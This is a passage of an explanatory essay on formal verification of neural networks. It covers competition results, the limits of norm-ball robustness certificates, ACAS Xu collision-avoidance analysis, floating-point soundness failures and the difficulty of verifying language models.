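| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | about 100 seconds |
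| VGG-16, large images | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

SDP-FO's three-hour runs would not fit within any of these limits.

In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report, seven tools completed the evaluation. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT, a French verifier based on zonotopes. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 instances in its regular track, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These were the leading tools, with two simple ones for comparison:

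| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN also had the top score on all six benchmarks of the extended track, which fewer participants had voted for. It combines optimized slopes, split multipliers and cuts, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It uses α-CROWN-style slopes, zonotopes and its own branch-and-bound solver on a GPU. None of the 13 teams describes a semidefinite relaxation or Lagrangian decomposition as part of its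 tool.

SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It ran without a GPU, which accounts for part of the difference, but most of the provable instances seem to need more than a single relaxation.

### What the scores measure

The competition is good evidence of which tools solve a given set of problems within minutes on similar hardware. It is weaker evidence of how a tool would do on a new problem, because participants vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track and choose their tools' settings. The organisers want less tuning in future. Scores are also scaled by the best tool, so a score of 100 doesn't show that a benchmark is nearly solved. A tool that solves 3 of 60 instances gets 100 if no rival solves more. The scores also don't reflect whether a specification is worth proving.

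The competition does not check proofs either. A tool that returns "holds" earns points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and local optimization, and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound, yet the competition counted 204 of them as correct. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that others can check.

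One benchmark avoids this weakness because its answers are known in advance. It consists of ReLU networks built from 100 random 3-SAT problems, half of them solvable, using the same kind of construction as the proof that verification is NP-hard.

Rounding errors also cause problems because specifications assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfied the specification exactly when run in a fixed software environment.

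Even the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, runs out of time on some images in a new benchmark of networks from certified training. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran the verifier on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the share varied widely between networks. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255, the verifier proved 66.04% of images robust on one network and timed out on 6.58%. On a wider version of the same network, it proved 60.28% robust and timed out on 14.33%. The true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62% for the first network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so these runs don't show which is more robust.

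## Whether norm-bounded certificates answered the safety concerns

The DeepMind researchers justified verification by pointing to failures that are rare, serious and hard to find by testing. Dathathri and colleagues begin with safety-critical uses, and their first example of a specification is that a robot should never enter certain unsafe states. Berrada and colleagues want to guarantee that a self-driving vehicle has a low probability of colliding with a pedestrian whose behaviour is uncertain. Most of the certificates in these papers, however, cover only small changes to the pixels of a test image.

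The 2019 post by Kohli and colleagues describes rare failures that a certificate for small pixel changes would not have covered, because they arose from new maze layouts, which change the image too much. The failures occurred in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which means by trial and error with rewards. Some agents matched human performance on average at finding a goal in 3D mazes, yet failed completely on a few surprisingly simple mazes. Random sampling almost never produced these mazes, but a search for the worst case did, and the agents often kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls.

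Kohli and colleagues did not claim that norm-bounded certificates answered the safety concerns. They called small perturbations an excellent testbed and said they had only begun work on specifications with direct real-world relevance.

### What a small ball is good for

Testing a classifier on new inputs requires knowing their correct labels. A norm ball contains every input within a fixed distance of a given input. If that distance is small enough, every image in the ball has the same label as the original, so no one has to label the new images. According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy studied perturbations within norm balls in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems.

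The hope that work on norm-bounded changes would carry over to other kinds of change mostly failed for defences. Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions optimized the norm-ball measure directly and did not seem to protect against other changes. Verification work carried over better. The certificates for pixel changes may have had little direct use, but the algorithms behind them were general. The 2018 dual also works for many other input sets, and later methods from the same group handled energy, label distances and random noise.

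Certificates also settle questions that attacks leave open. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences in total were less robust than their inventors had reported. A common warning sign is that a model appears more robust against a stronger attacker, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion.

When Berrada and colleagues' Bayesian network was attacked, its detection score rose as the permitted perturbation grew. The guaranteed score was loose, but if it was computed correctly, no later attack within the same limits can push the truncated network's score below it.

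The case for verification is even stronger for small controllers. A collision-avoidance network may have only five inputs, each with a known range, so a specification can cover a whole region of operating conditions instead of a neighbourhood around each test point.

### Attackers who leave the ball

Gilmer and colleagues ask what a real attacker would be free to do. They distinguish five levels of freedom and look for an existing product or service that fits each:

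| What the attacker's input must do | Example |
|---|---|
| look identical to a given input | none found |
| keep the content of a given input | streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| look unsuspicious | a disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition and guards |
| carry a certain payload | spam or malware |
| nothing in particular | unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

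More than fifty defence papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by a limited amount, measured in some norm. These rules most closely match the first row of the table, the only row without an example. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping and other obvious changes, and a spammer can compose an image from scratch.

Stop signs were a popular motivation for this research. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign could compute a subtle sticker pattern, but could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway, and a classifier that resists subtle stickers does not help with that.

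Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes some pixel values by their full range where black meets white. That is more than 127 times the 2/255 that most of the CIFAR-10 certificates for SDP-FO allow.

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well robustness within a norm ball carries over to other changes. They took an adversarially trained MNIST network that had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. Their own attack left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and altered the rest of the background freely. A person could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Nobody had certified this network, but a certificate for changes of up to 0.3 would not have ruled out this result, because the attack used larger changes.

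The simplest attack is to submit unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that lower accuracy on these images, such as certified training, make this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others on this point in a separate subsection. He argued that the volume of inputs that cause errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. He also argued that how much clean accuracy to give up should depend on how often an attacker is likely to be present. In one comparison he had worked on, a defended network was worth using if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs and kept to the assumed limits.

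The same calculation is possible for certified training. Suppose an ordinary network fails on every attacked image, and a share $p$ of the inputs comes from an attacker who stays within the ball. In Mao and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP at 8/255 has 54.3% clean accuracy and 35.4% verified accuracy, compared with 91.3% clean accuracy for the ordinary network. It guarantees better overall accuracy if

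$$54.3\,(1-p)+35.4\,p>91.3\,(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above 51%. At 2/255 the threshold is 16%. Average accuracy is the wrong measure if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, and in that case the thresholds are lower. Even so, the smaller radius is much easier to justify, and few systems receive half of their inputs from attackers who obey a norm limit.

### Test points and new inputs

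In their 2017 post on the cleverhans blog, Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot had already pointed out that a certificate holds only around the chosen point, and that nobody can list every natural input a classifier will receive. They also called the usual norm balls somewhat arbitrary. The true region in which the label should stay the same is presumably larger and irregular.

Qin and colleagues cannot define the set of all "reasonable" inputs, so they settle for what they call a weaker form of verification, which assumes that inputs close to valid ones are also reasonable.

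Certificates at test points still give some information about new inputs. SDP-FO proved the adversarially trained MNIST network robust on 439 of 500 test images. If those images are a random sample, it would prove the network robust on about 88% of new images from the same source, give or take 3 percentage points.

Like testing, however, this inference needs a very large sample to show that failures are rare. If a verifier proves all of $n$ random images robust, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail on less than about $3/n$ of new ones. With 500 images, that limit is 0.6%. A limit of one in a million would take about 3 million certificates with no failures. At the 6 seconds per image that β-CROWN needed on some CIFAR-10 networks, this would take about 200 days on one GPU, which is feasible. But no image classifier in the experiments came close to having every image certified, and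 the result would hold only while new inputs resembled the sample.

A fast verifier could instead check each input as it arrives. This would show whether a small sensor error could change the network's answer, but not whether the answer is right, since a classifier that labels every image "cat" passes the check at any perturbation radius.

### Writing the specification

These objections would all remain even if a solver found the exact worst case in every norm ball, because that would not determine which inputs matter or which outputs are acceptable.

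Dathathri and colleagues suggest generative models for specifications with no simple formula, but these do not remove this difficulty, because the certificate covers only what the generator has learned to produce. If a face generator never produces faces lit strongly from one side, the proof does not apply to such faces, and the certificate does not indicate the omission.

Probabilistic specifications have the same weakness. Berrada and colleagues warn that their guarantees depend on an accurate model of uncertainty. An inaccurate model can make a system look more reliable than it is, which they say can have "catastrophic consequences in safety-critical scenarios". If a model of pedestrians gives no probability to someone turning back halfway across the road, a proof that collisions are rare would leave out those collisions, even if the rest of the verification were rigorous. They advise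 special care in designing the specification, because verification does not check whether the model of uncertainty is accurate.

### Experience in aviation

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-known test of verification outside image classification. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, advises horizontal turns to avoid an intruder. Its design relied on a large lookup table, so engineers proposed compressing the table into neural networks. Katz and colleagues studied 45 prototype networks with 300 ReLUs each, which many researchers have since used as a benchmark.

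Most of this work proved open-loop properties, which concern a single decision, such as when to advise "clear of conflict". The system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole series of decisions, which is a closed-loop property. Open-loop properties don't guarantee this, because a network could always advise a turn when an intruder is near but keep switching between left and right, so that the aircraft flies nearly straight ahead.

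Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid, which makes the network's possible inputs finite, and worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. When this failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occurred in the original system, without rounding. The networks could therefore satisfy the open-loop properties that others had proved and still fail to prevent collisions.

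This result counts against narrow specifications but supports formal analysis. The system had few inputs and known equations of motion, so researchers could state the property that mattered and find real violations of it. It was an early prototype, so its collisions are not evidence about aircraft in service.

Industry studies report a similar mixture of proofs and faults. Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev used the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network (Cofer 2023). They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which the designers had not intended. Cofer's slides list coverage of the input space as an open question. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based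 Systems in the Aircraft Domain* describes using another verifier, Venus, on two Boeing systems to find the conditions under which they operate safely or produce counterexamples.

Specifications are easier to write when a network replaces something engineers already understand. ACAS Xu's networks, for example, imitate a table. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial talk, uses networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. For such a network, physics suggests properties that should hold over the whole operating range. For instance, a higher landing speed should not shorten the estimated distance if everything else stays the same. Image classifiers are harder to specify because nothing comparable defines what a cat looks like.

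The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could support learning assurance, EASA's framework for showing that developers built a machine-learning component properly. Their project, ForMuLA, covered machine learning in general but concentrated on neural networks. According to EASA, one aim was to show that the learning algorithm and the trained model are stable. Stability under small input changes is close to what norm-bounded certificates prove, so they fit naturally into such a process, alongside evidence about the data and the rest of the system.

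The role of formal proofs in aviation certification is not yet settled. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* notes that the agency's guidance identifies several areas where more research is needed to find efficient and practicable ways to show compliance. The aviation studies are good evidence that engineers can use verifiers to find faults in small networks, but they do not show that a regulator has approved an aircraft because of such a proof.

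### Proofs about real numbers, programs with rounding

Even with the right specification, a certificate may not hold for the deployed program. Verifiers usually model a network as a function of real numbers, but the program uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found efficient ways to produce inputs that exposed false proofs from two verifiers.

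A verifier that rounds more carefully can still issue a certificate that fails for the deployed program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program could give. The two differ partly because the order of additions matters in floating-point arithmetic. In 64-bit floating point, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ computed from left to right gives 0, because $2^{53}+1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. Subtracting first gives 1. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from a CPU, and parallel programs can change the order between runs.

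Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks whose behaviour depended on the computing environment. The same network could classify about 98% of test images correctly in one environment and almost none in another. They ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN and MN-BaB, and each missed at least two of the hidden behaviours. They also proved that interval arithmetic and several of its refinements can give bounds that exclude outputs the deployed network may produce.

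This is strong evidence against treating a certificate as an unconditional guarantee about software. It is weaker evidence about the certificates in the DeepMind papers, because the test networks were sabotaged and ordinary training isn't known to produce such extreme sensitivity. A bound of $-0.5$ will usually hold despite small rounding differences, but a bound of $-0.0000001$ may not. The danger is greater when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who could hide a behaviour that appears only on the customer's machine.

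A guarantee for the deployed program must account for its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for a deterministic program if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding. They also mention the alternative of fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have known limits, but they offer no practically sound verifier of their own. Both approaches are more practical for a small controller on dedicated hardware than for a large model spread across many GPUs.

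### Language models and proofs about whole systems

Today's language models have billions of parameters, while the sentence classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had about 4,000 and its largest image network had 138 million. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, and size is not the only obstacle.

A norm ball is hard to interpret for text. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of numbers. Most points in a ball around that vector correspond to no word, and a small ball may contain no other word. A paraphrase with the same meaning can lie far outside it. A verifier could use a list of permitted substitutions instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A 100-word prompt has about 162 million versions if each word has ten substitutes and at most three words are changed, and a proof for all of them would still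 cover only that one original prompt.

Language models also generate text one piece at a time, each based on the text so far. As with ACAS Xu, proving a property of a single step does not establish what happens over many steps. The properties people care about most, such as never helping someone plan a crime, have no agreed formula. Developers could train a second network to judge the replies, but a proof would then establish only that the replies pass that network's test.

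Proponents of "guaranteed safe AI" accept that proofs about a network alone are too narrow. They want a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu is a small example, in which the model describes the motion of two aircraft and the specification is that they never collide.

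Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model or specification for a system that deals with people and institutions. The warning from Berrada and colleagues applies here on a larger scale, since a proof is only as reliable as the model it assumes. One response is to leave the large model unverified and have it design small controllers or programs that existing tools can check. The large model's size is then less of an obstacle, but someone still has to write the specification for each controller, and the large model's other outputs remain unproved.
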